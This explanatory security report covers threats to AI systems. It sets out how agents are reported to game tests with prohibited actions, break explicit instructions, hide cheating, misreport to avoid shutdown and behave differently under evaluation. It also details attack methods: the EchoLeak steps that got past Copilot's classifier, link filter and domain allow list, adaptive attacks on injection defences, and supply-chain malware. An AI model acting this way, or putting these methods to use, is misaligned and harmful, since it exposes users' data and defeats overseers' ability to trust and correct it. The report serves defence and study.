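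The attacker's prior knowledge matters too. If only one in every 100 people with unusual records was in the training data, about half of the people flagged by the same attack would be non-members.

The evidence suggests that membership inference is a real but limited threat to LLMs. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. In practical settings, the attack ranked a random member of the training data above a random non-member less than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Even this result required training many reference models on data like the target's, which few real attackers could afford to do for a commercial LLM.

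NSA names differential privacy as the control for this attack. It adds noise to limit how much any one record can affect the result. In its strictest form, with a privacy setting ε, an attack's true-positive rate can't exceed e^ε times its false-positive rate. If ε is 1, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly flag at most about 2.7% of members, compared with 99% for the unusual records in the table. The noise also makes the model less accurate and training more expensive, so developers have to decide how much protection the data needs.

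### Model inversion and training-data extraction

An attacker can carry out model inversion on a face-recognition model by starting with a random image and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the model's confidence score for a named person. The result may resemble that person's training photographs. The attacker needs detailed confidence scores or a copy of the model, and the model's operator may see thousands of odd, slowly changing queries.

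A more direct method with an LLM is to get it to reproduce text it has memorised. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues tried this on four commercial LLMs by giving each one the opening of a book and repeatedly asking it to continue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after a jailbreak, reproduced almost 96% of one book nearly word for word. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue and reproduced only 4% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

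This attack needs only ordinary access, but its success depends on the text being targeted. Models memorise repeated text more readily, and famous books appear many times in web data. A customer record that appears once is much less exposed, although fine-tuning repeatedly on a small set of records raises the risk.

The NSA recommends masking personal details or replacing them with realistic substitutes before training. It advises removing duplicates, mainly to keep models accurate, but this also reduces memorisation. The agency also says that outputs should generally carry the same classification as the data that went in. A chatbot trained on confidential files should therefore not be open to the public.

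### Model extraction

A competitor or criminal can copy a model without breaking into the computer that stores it. They send it a large number of inputs, record the answers and train their own model to give the same ones. The copy may be worth money, and it also lets an attacker practise evasion in private. They need only an account, or several if the supplier limits use. The supplier sees heavy, systematic querying that looks like legitimate use by a customer.

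Carlini and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), recovered the exact values of the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20 in queries. The attack depended on interface features that revealed detailed probabilities, and OpenAI later restricted those features. The final layer is only a small part of a model, so the attack did not produce a working copy, but it showed that an interface can reveal more than its owner intends.

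Much of the data security guidance doesn't address this attack. Encryption and secure storage stop a thief from taking files but have no effect on someone who pays for the model's answers. The relevant measures are access controls and a secure query interface. Suppliers also need usage limits and logs that let them link accounts that behave alike.

### The PyTorch dependency of December 2022

Most AI systems consist largely of other people's software. Developers install packages from public indexes such as PyPI, the main index for Python. Each package may require others, called dependencies, and an attacker who controls one dependency can run code on every machine that installs it.

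An early and simple case involved PyTorch, a widely used library for building models. Its maintainers published daily test versions, called nightly builds, on their own package index. These builds needed a package named torchtriton, which was on the same index. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI, Python's public package index, so someone could upload a malicious package under it, and did. When pip, Python's standard installer, found the name on both indexes, it chose the PyPI version.

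People who installed a PyTorch nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December 2022 received the attacker's package. The malicious program ran when code loaded the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default. It collected the username, environment variables (settings that often contain passwords and keys), SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) and up to 1,000 files from the home folder. It sent this data out hidden in encrypted DNS queries, which computers use to look up internet addresses.

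PyTorch's maintainers learned of the package at about 16:40 GMT on 30 December. They removed the affected builds, renamed the dependency to pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack. Users of the stable version were not affected. The attack did not require breaking into any PyTorch system or knowing anything about machine learning.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

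LiteLLM is a package that lets an application switch between LLMs from different suppliers. It often holds the access keys for all of them, which makes it an attractive target.

The attack began with a different product, Aqua's security scanner Trivy. Aqua had disclosed a breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials over several days instead of all at once, so an intruder with one working key could have collected the new ones. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy itself on 19 March.

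LiteLLM ran the security scanner Trivy automatically whenever it built a new version. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), identified three weaknesses that let the attackers through. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a known version, so the build fetched the compromised one. Every step of the build shared one environment. That environment also contained long-lived keys for publishing LiteLLM, which the compromised scanner could therefore read.

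At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers used the stolen access to upload version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon after. Both contained code to steal cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and other secrets and send them to an address that looked like LiteLLM's own. The second version also included a file that Python runs every time it starts, even if the user never opens LiteLLM. Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, raised the alarm after the malware severely disrupted his machine.

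Accounts differ on how long the exposure lasted. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 1 hour 19 minutes from upload to the first report and 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figures are more credible because it carried out the quarantine and published a breakdown by stage. LiteLLM's page includes scripts for finding affected builds, but their default search window ends at 12:44 UTC, about half an hour before the quarantine on PyPI's timing. Anyone who uses the scripts should extend the window to 16:00, the end of the period in which LiteLLM says installations may be affected.

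Users downloaded the malicious versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. The package normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, so PyPI concluded that 40% to 50% of installations automatically take the newest version. One company's automated build may install a package hundreds of times, so the download count doesn't measure the number of victims. A later report, eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, cites researchers who think more than 2,500 organisations may have lost credentials, but notes that estimates vary considerably.

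People who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the software, were not affected because the image used pinned dependencies. LiteLLM replaced its keys, brought in the security firm Mandiant and began moving to isolated build steps and short-lived publishing credentials.

Seven months later, attackers struck again. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they used stolen GitHub access tokens to push and approve malicious packages on PyPI and Docker. An approval step gives little protection when attackers can use the stolen credential to approve their own packages.

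### Malicious files in model repositories

Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, carries similar risks. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a copy of an OpenAI release there under a similar-looking name. The page included instructions to run a script, which installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The page showed 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that HiddenLayer thought this figure was almost certainly inflated. A high download count is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

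Attackers can also hide malware in a model file. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the company malspark scanned 3.27 million repositories and found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads in total. Two of the model files contained a remote-control program for Windows, stored after the weights. Each of these files also included a template that formats every prompt, which made the model begin each reply with a command to unpack and run the program. The other three models gave coding agents similar instructions.

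Five in 3.27 million is a very low rate, although a scan finds only the tricks it is designed to detect. The two Windows models received their trigger in an update on 26 November, after people had already downloaded earlier versions. This timing is more instructive than the rate, because a company that had checked an earlier version and then accepted updates automatically would have installed the trigger.

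### Which controls would have mattered

The agencies wrote the May 2025 guidance for data, not software packages, but several of its practices would have helped in both package compromises if organisations had applied them to code.

| Practice in the guidance | PyTorch, 2022 | LiteLLM, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Check a hash at download | Would have blocked the package, because the attacker's file differed from the maintainers' file | Would have protected users who had locked an earlier version and its hash |
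| Require a digital signature | Would have blocked the package if pip had demanded the maintainers' signature | Would have worked only if the signing key was out of the scanner's reach |
| Use authoritative sources and track provenance | Would have helped if the installer had been told to take torchtriton only from PyTorch's index | A provenance check could have shown that the release had bypassed the usual build |
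| Isolate sensitive operations and restrict access | No effect on the upload; could have limited what the malware read | Would probably have stopped the attack by keeping publishing keys away from the scanner |
| Encrypt stored data | Little effect, since the malware ran with the user's own access | Little effect, for the same reason |

PyPI recommends a "cooldown" during which an installer ignores newly published packages, a measure missing from the data guidance. Three days would have been more than enough to block the LiteLLM attack, but not the torchtriton attack, because that package was available for about five days before the maintainers found out. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises pairing it with a scanner that lets those fixes through.

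### Poisoning compared with ordinary software compromise

An attacker who wants a company's data or money has little reason to start by poisoning training data. That requires placing documents months before a model's release, hoping they survive filtering and later training, and then finding a way to use the trigger on a system that matters. Someone with stolen cloud keys can often read the data or change the model directly. The LiteLLM attackers needed no knowledge of machine learning, and their malware began collecting credentials within minutes.

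Poisoning is a serious threat because the backdoors it creates are hard to find and remove. Users noticed the LiteLLM malware in 79 minutes, and PyPI could remove it for everyone at once. With a backdoor, there is no equivalent of a bad version number to withdraw. Standard tests miss it, other developers may build on the affected model before anyone finds it, and no established procedure can confirm that it is gone. The safest remedy is to retrain the model on clean data, which requires the developer to know which data was clean.

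Ordinary compromises can also be hard to undo. Aqua took several days to replace its keys after the breach it disclosed on 1 March, and this delay probably let the attackers reach Trivy and, from there, LiteLLM. The two kinds of attack can also combine, because stolen credentials may give attackers access to the storage where a company keeps its training data.

For an operator that rents a model and never trains one, package and credential security deserves most of the budget. Pinned versions, isolated builds and short-lived keys protect against attacks that have already happened at scale. A developer that trains on web data or customer conversations needs the same measures and should also record the source and hash of its data from the start, because it can't reconstruct that record once it suspects an attack.

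## Prompt injection and the misuse of an agent's permissions

An attacker may be able to misuse an agent's credentials without stealing them. In prompt injection, the attacker writes text that an LLM treats as an instruction, and the agent acts on it with its own permissions. The damage therefore depends on those permissions as much as on the model.

### Why a language model can't separate instructions from data

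An LLM receives instructions and retrieved documents as one stream of text and predicts each new token from all of it. A developer can put labels around a document to mark it as data, but the labels are also tokens in that stream. Training makes the model more likely to treat the labeled text as data, but nothing in the model guarantees that it will.

Security staff often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on the databases behind websites. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a command, the visitor can type a command and read or change the whole database. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

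In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post for the UK NCSC, David C argues that comparing the two is dangerous because LLMs have no equivalent of the parameterised query. In his example, a recruiter asks an LLM to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. Filters, training and labels can make the model less likely to obey, but the model still has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He concludes that developers may never fully remove prompt injection. OpenAI admitted much the same that month, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

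The argument gives today's buyers reason to record prompt injection as a remaining risk and to distrust any product that claims to "stop" it, though it concerns current LLMs and doesn't rule out a future model with a firm boundary. David C suggests that a system that can't tolerate this risk may be a poor use for an LLM. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them.

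### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system. For example, a customer might try to persuade a support agent to open someone else's account. In indirect injection, the attacker plants the instructions in text the agent reads, and may have no access to the agent itself.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injection by whose intentions are defeated. A jailbreak defeats those of the model's designer, while prompt injection defeats those of the system's user, for example by stealing their files or sending email in their name.

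Direct injection and jailbreaks overlap, because the same wording may get a model to reveal a customer's record or to write malware. The distinction matters more after an incident. An operator can respond to a jailbreak by suspending the user's account, but the user is usually the victim of an indirect injection, so responders need to find the planted text, remove it and check which other users' agents have read it.

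### Privilege, configuration and structural risks

David C advises designers to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to every tool the agent can call. In the May 2026 guidance, ASD's ACSC describes how that access becomes broader than anyone intended.

Agents often have more access than they need because it was convenient to grant. A calendar bot may be able to read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, or an email assistant may be able to write to any inbox. An agent can also inherit permissions from a role designed for another purpose.

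This can produce a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone tricks into doing what they lack the authority to do themselves. The patching agent that deleted firewall logs for an insider was one. Developers can fix the problem in ordinary software by making the program check whose request it is carrying out. David C calls an LLM "inherently confusable" because it can't reliably tell whose request it is following. The check therefore has to happen in software outside the model.

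An attacker who steals an agent's keys or tokens can call its tools directly, bypassing the model and any safeguards in it. The logs then show the attacker's actions as permitted actions by a trusted agent. Organisations sometimes leave these keys and tokens unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents or store them badly. ASD's ACSC recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, keeping a register of approved agents and refusing any key that isn't on it.

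Stale permission checks, such as the cached decisions in the support-agent scenario, are a configuration risk. Outdated allow lists have a similar effect. Checking authorisation centrally on every request fixes this, but it adds some delay and requires the authorisation service to stay available.

Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and outside services:

- Impostor tools. An attacker publishes a tool under a real tool's name or a similar one, much as someone did with the torchtriton package. Agents add a further weakness because they choose tools by reading their descriptions, and they choose persuasively described tools more often. A tool can also send instructions back to the model. The agencies recommend an approved list of tools and versions, with descriptions in a standard, neutral format.
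- Trust between agents. If one agent fully trusts another, an attacker who compromises the second can influence the first. Authentication shows which agent sent a message, but it doesn't show that the agent is behaving properly, so the receiving system also needs to check the content.
- Resource exhaustion. An attacker can do this deliberately with a sponge attack, but poor design can have the same effect. In one of the agencies' scenarios, agents keep replanning and handing vague subtasks to each other until the system runs short of resources. Some then produce false outputs that others accept, and one picks a malicious tool. Limits on call rates and task length would interrupt the loop early.

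### Where controls would break the procurement attack

The agencies' procurement scenario combines several of these risks: an attacker reaches an agent's payment powers through a minor tool. The table matches the scenario to the agencies' controls, which they list separately.

| Stage of the attack | Control that would break the chain | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts | Separate agents for reading, drafting and paying, each with minimum access | The paying agent may believe a false request from the drafting agent |
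| Staff review permissions only at first deployment | Authorisation on every request, with credentials that expire when the task ends | The central rules may themselves be too generous |
| Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's outputs | Validation of each handoff against an independent record | The attacker may be able to alter that record |
| The attacker compromises a low-risk tool and inherits the agent's privileges | An approved tool list, and a separate, narrow identity for each tool | An approved tool may become malicious in an update |
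| The attacker sends crafted requests, and the agent changes contracts and approves payments | Human approval for both contract changes and payments | A busy approver may accept a plausible request |
| The logs show normal actions by a trusted agent, which delays detection | Logs the agent can't edit, recording which tool or person began each request | Logging finds the fraud but doesn't prevent it |

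The approval stage deserves the most attention because a control there works however the attacker got in. That control has to cover changes to contracts as well as payments. If the agent can change a supplier's price or bank details in the contract, the payment will match the contract and the approver will see no discrepancy.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a vulnerability catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, let an outsider steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails, files and Teams chats and giving the results to an LLM. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft.

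Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how his team got past each safeguard:

1. Microsoft ran a classifier to catch injected instructions. The researchers addressed theirs to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let the email through.
2. Copilot had to retrieve the email before it could follow it. The researchers wrote a long message with sections on common workplace topics, which made it likely to match an employee's later question.
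3. The text told Copilot to take the most sensitive information it could see and put it in a web address. It also told Copilot not to cite the email, so the employee would not know where the instruction had come from.
4. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. The researchers used that format for an image, which the browser tries to load without a click.
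5. The browser would load images only from approved domains. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched any address it received, so the service passed the request, with the stolen data in it, to the researchers' server.

The employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both treated it as a flaw that let an attacker steal information without an account or any action by the victim.

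Nobody has reported an attack on customers that used EchoLeak. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported that Microsoft said in its disclosure there had been no exploitation in the wild, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Microsoft ran the service and was best placed to detect an attack, but outsiders can't verify its claim. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but it was a demonstration by researchers. Its novelty is also open to dispute, since Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

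Microsoft began working on a fix by April 2025 and completed it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure on 11 June. Customers didn't have to do anything, and Ravia believes no setting available to them would have prevented the attack. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside emails from internal documents in the prompt, filtering incoming text, basing access on where content came from, and tightening the list of domains the browser may contact.

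Stopping the system from sending data out is the most dependable of these measures because it doesn't require anyone to recognise a malicious email. More generally, Willison calls the combination of private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". A system with all three is open to this kind of theft, and removing any one prevents it.

Operators may also find such a theft hard to detect. In a related flaw called ShadowLeak, a crafted email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent collect data from a connected Gmail account and send it to an attacker. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's network and device monitoring might have recorded nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that ShadowLeak, too,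 is not evidence of a campaign against real victims.

### A public competition to attack agents

The largest experiment of 2025 was a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. One agent was a medical clerk that could look up patients but was told to discuss only the current user's records. AI judges scored the attempts, and human experts heard appeals.

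The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model broke its rules repeatedly. The organisers' main measure was the share of user sessions with a violation, which was 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%.

Indirect injection therefore looks much more dangerous, but the two routes aren't directly comparable because they covered different mixes of tasks, and one category had no indirect attacks. The tools were also simulated, and the participants were paid volunteers who could see how the agent responded and try again. A criminal who emails a stranger's agent usually gets much less feedback.

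The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models. A single query produced violations for 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model, and the figure approached 100% for most models after ten queries. These rates are a poor guide to how often a new attack would succeed, because the organisers chose attacks that had already worked. Some of the models had not been in the contest, so the results show that attacks transfer from one model to another. Larger or more capable models were not consistently safer.

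### Testing defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence against a fixed set of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, argued that this is misleading because a real attacker studies the defence and adapts. They tested 12 published defences with automated methods that proposed an attack, scored the result and revised the attack. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants.

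Most of the defences had reported success rates near zero for attackers. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them:

- Two defences changed the prompt, by marking the trusted text or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Attack success rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to more than 95%.
- MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injection, went from 2% to 96% on simulated agent tasks.
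- Three separate detectors that screen text for attacks let more than 90% through. A fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.
- MELON runs each task twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the data is probably giving the orders. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time, and 95% when the attacker knew how the defence worked.

On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A supplier that tests only with automated search will therefore miss some weaknesses.

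The study shows that a low attack success rate on a fixed test is weak evidence of safety. Its rates don't predict what an ordinary criminal would achieve, because the researchers assumed ample computing power and, in the detector tests, let the attack program see the detector's confidence score. The rates also don't rank the defences, which faced different tests.

### Rates in 2026 system cards

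Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its February 2026 report on the model's abilities and safety tests, showed that prompt injection results depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that injection failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without them and 57.1% with them.

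By July, the figures were much lower. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the indirect injection results from the card for Claude Opus 5. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the previous version, Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in the 129 scenarios of Anthropic's own test of browser agents.

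This is the best evidence against pessimism about training. If models keep improving at this rate, casual attacks may soon fail almost every time. But zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of about 2.3%, even if the scenarios are a fair sample of real attacks. TechFeed, a Japanese news site, reports that the 15-attempt benchmark uses 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios and that Anthropic helped develop it. Nasr and colleagues criticised this kind of test, which uses a fixed set of attacks, and a developer that helps build a test may know better than its rivals how to prepare for it.

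Buyers can't easily compare suppliers' resistance to prompt injection because the suppliers report different things. VentureBeat compared safety documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in spring 2026 and found that Anthropic gave results for four kinds of use, with repeated attempts for some. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3.

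### Why repeated attempts matter

Attackers can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

When p is 1% and k is 100, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A defence that stops 99% of attempts will therefore probably fail at least once against someone who sends 100 emails. To keep that chance below 1% over 1,000 attempts, p would have to be about 0.001%, or one in 100,000. The single-attempt rate for Opus 5 is 200 times as high.

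In practice, attempts are often not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for an earlier model at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, which can be compared with the formula. The table adds the 2026 figures.

| Model and test | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, tool use | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
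| Opus 4.5, tool use | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, indirect injection | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, indirect injection | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the chance of success every time. A likely reason is that it applies one average rate to both easy and hard targets. Suppose each attempt succeeds 2% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the other half. The average is 1%, from which the formula predicts a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The actual chance is 87% in the vulnerable half and zero in the rest, or 43% overall.

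Other kinds of dependence increase the risk. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance next time, so the formula can underestimate a skilled attacker's chance of success. An email that works on one company's agent may also work on the agents of every other company that uses the same model and settings.

Operators can reduce the number of attempts, k, as well as the success rate of each attempt, p. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so he recommends logging failed tool calls and responding to them. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, blocking an attacker after 10 attempts instead of 100 cuts the chance of a breach from 63% to about 10%, assuming the attempts are independent and the attacker can't return under another name.

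### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it stops | Cost | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | Known and careless attacks | Cheap to add, but blocks some legitimate text | Attackers can always rephrase, and a malicious request may look like office routine |
| Training the model | A growing share of attacks, including some new ones | Falls mainly on the developer; operators must keep updating | The remaining failures are hard to predict, and persistent attackers look for them |
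| Separating trusted from untrusted data | Labels stop simple attacks; fixed workflows stop outside text from adding new steps | Labels are cheap; fixed workflows make the agent less flexible | Labels aren't binding, and text can still corrupt the content of an approved step |
| Limiting permissions | Any action outside the agent's access, however clever the injection | Design work, more credentials and fewer features | The attacker can still misuse the access the agent needs for its job |
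| Human approval | High-impact actions that a reviewer recognises as wrong | Staff time and delay | Reviewers can't keep pace, and many harmful steps never reach them |

Nasr and colleagues found that combining several filters didn't solve the problem, but they still recommend filters as one limited layer of defence, because these block opportunistic attacks. David C is most sceptical of filters that search for known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

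Separation works better in the software around the model than in the prompt. ASD's ACSC recommends explicit control flows that keep an agent's plans within authorised actions. For example, a program could fix the steps of a task before the agent opens any outside document, and refuse to add more. A request to summarise an email could not then lead to a payment, though the summary might still be false. The drawback is that the agent could no longer change its plan in response to something useful it had read.

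Limiting permissions has the strongest case for coming first because it works even when the model is completely fooled. But the usual version may not be enough. In EchoLeak, Copilot could read only what the employee could read, which many organisations would regard as least privilege. The danger came from combining that access with an outsider's email and a way to send data out. David C endorses a stricter rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, Copilot could not have used internal files in the same task as an outsider's email. But many people buy an assistant to combine the two, and a company may refuse to give that up.

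Human approval is easiest to justify for rare actions that are hard to undo. ASD's ACSC says designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need it, and gives system resets and the deletion of critical records as examples. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds payments, data exports and changes to access. Reviewing every action is rarely practical. If a support agent issued 200 refunds a day and each review took two minutes, reviewers would spend almost seven hours a day on them. Reviewing only refunds above a set amount would save time, but an attacker could keep each refund just below it. The agencies also acknowledge that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. During EchoLeak, nobody would have seen an approval request, because Copilot was only answering a question.

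The support agent's operator should therefore put the refund check and the single-customer credential in place before improving the filter. A customer who injects instructions into their own ticket could then reach only their own records and any refund they were already due. An instruction in a document the agent retrieves is harder to contain, because the agent would follow it with access to the account of whichever customer had a ticket open. The operator should also stop the agent from loading outside images or sending data to unapproved addresses, including through a trusted service that forwards requests.

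## Failures that need no attacker

An agent with valid credentials can cause the same loss as an intruder by deleting a database, disclosing a customer's file or switching off a security control. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies therefore cover an agent's own behaviour as well as attacks on it. Monitoring that looks for unauthorised access may miss this harm because the agent is authorised. The agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

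Developers have also begun to plan for failures that involve no attacker. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which describes safeguards for the company's GPT-6 Astra model, lists two routes to severe cyber harm: malicious people using the model, and the model itself taking unauthorised action.

### Shortcuts and misread instructions

Specification gaming happens because a written objective is usually a stand-in for what people want. For example, a support agent told to keep the number of open tickets low can meet that target by closing tickets unanswered. ASD's ACSC asks developers to search for such shortcuts with adversarial tests and to build security constraints into training alongside performance goals. Operators should set explicit "do-not-do" rules, and can also track a second measure that the shortcut would make worse, such as how many customers reopen their tickets.

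Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined sometimes tried to cheat on the institute's cyber security tests by taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The tests reward models for getting round obstacles, so the rates may be lower in office work.

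An agent can also misread a request that leaves out something the person took for granted. If a manager asks it to "remove old customer accounts", it might delete the accounts of the longest-standing customers when the manager meant unused accounts. ASD's ACSC recommends that agents stop and ask a person when they are uncertain, but an agent that is confident in the wrong interpretation won't ask. A fixed rule that a person must approve any bulk deletion works whether or not the agent is uncertain, provided the approver sees which records will be deleted.

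AI systems can also break clear instructions. Milli Chronicle (2026), an online news outlet, describes research that collected cases from everyday use. In one, a system deleted and archived large numbers of emails, then acknowledged that it had broken explicit instructions. In another, a system that was not supposed to alter some code created a second process to do it. These are second-hand accounts with little technical detail, but they illustrate why withholding a permission is safer than telling an agent not to use it.

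### Deception and behaviour under test

ASD's ACSC warns that agents can take actions "that humans would interpret as sycophantic or deceptive". An agent might misreport its actions to avoid being shut down, or conceal a vulnerability it was supposed to report. The quoted wording leaves open whether a model intends to deceive, but intent matters little to an operator who relies on a false report. The agencies trace the problem to developers optimising agents for performance on key tests.

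The main control is to have more than one independent monitor compare what the agent reports with records from the systems it used. When AISI questioned models that had cheated, the models often failed to admit it, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, so investigators should treat an agent's explanation as a lead to check against the logs.

Agents may also change their behaviour when a situation resembles an evaluation, so good results before launch can overstate how safe an agent will be afterwards. ASD's ACSC advises evaluators to vary the timing and context of tests, including whether other agents are present. Operators should keep testing after launch and extend an agent's autonomy in stages.

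An agent that makes the opposite mistake, taking the real world for a simulation, may do real damage. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* describes four incidents in which testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

### Chains of tools and agents

Organisations tend to grant permissions one at a time, but an agent can combine them in ways nobody considered. Suppose the support agent may read account records and post updates on a public status page. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but the agent would disclose personal data if it illustrated an outage by pasting in an affected customer's record. Reviewers should therefore ask what an agent could do by combining its permissions. ASD's ACSC suggests testing several agents together and introducing faults deliberately. It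 also recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it does something unexpected, and prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges.

Errors can also spread along a chain of agents. Developers typically train LLMs to produce text that people rate highly, which is different from training them to recognise the limits of their knowledge. A model may make up something plausible to fill a gap and pass it to the next agent as fact. If each of five agents is right 98% of the time and any error spoils the result, the chance of a correct result is 0.98^5, or about 90%. This assumes errors are independent and no agent corrects another.

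The agencies recommend checking critical facts against several sources and having redundant agents check each other. A database is a stronger check than a second agent built on the same model, which may make the same factual error. An agent connected to a database can still get facts wrong, because it may rely on what it learned in training without indicating that it has.

When a multi-agent system makes a wrong payment, staff may be unable to tell whether the planning, retrieval or execution agent caused it. Each agent saw only part of the task and may have its own log. Rerunning the task may not help, because an agent can act differently on the same prompt. ASD's ACSC recommends a single audit log for all exchanges between agents, with a record of who delegated what to whom. For the investigation, it suggests Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a companion method to STPA that looks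 for causes across the whole system.

### Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, published a broader list, the *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*. The team used failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which analysts list the ways each part of a system could fail and work out the consequences. It applied the method to current agents and to designs it expected in future, drawing on interviews with practitioners and on threat modelling across companies. Much of the first edition was therefore prediction.

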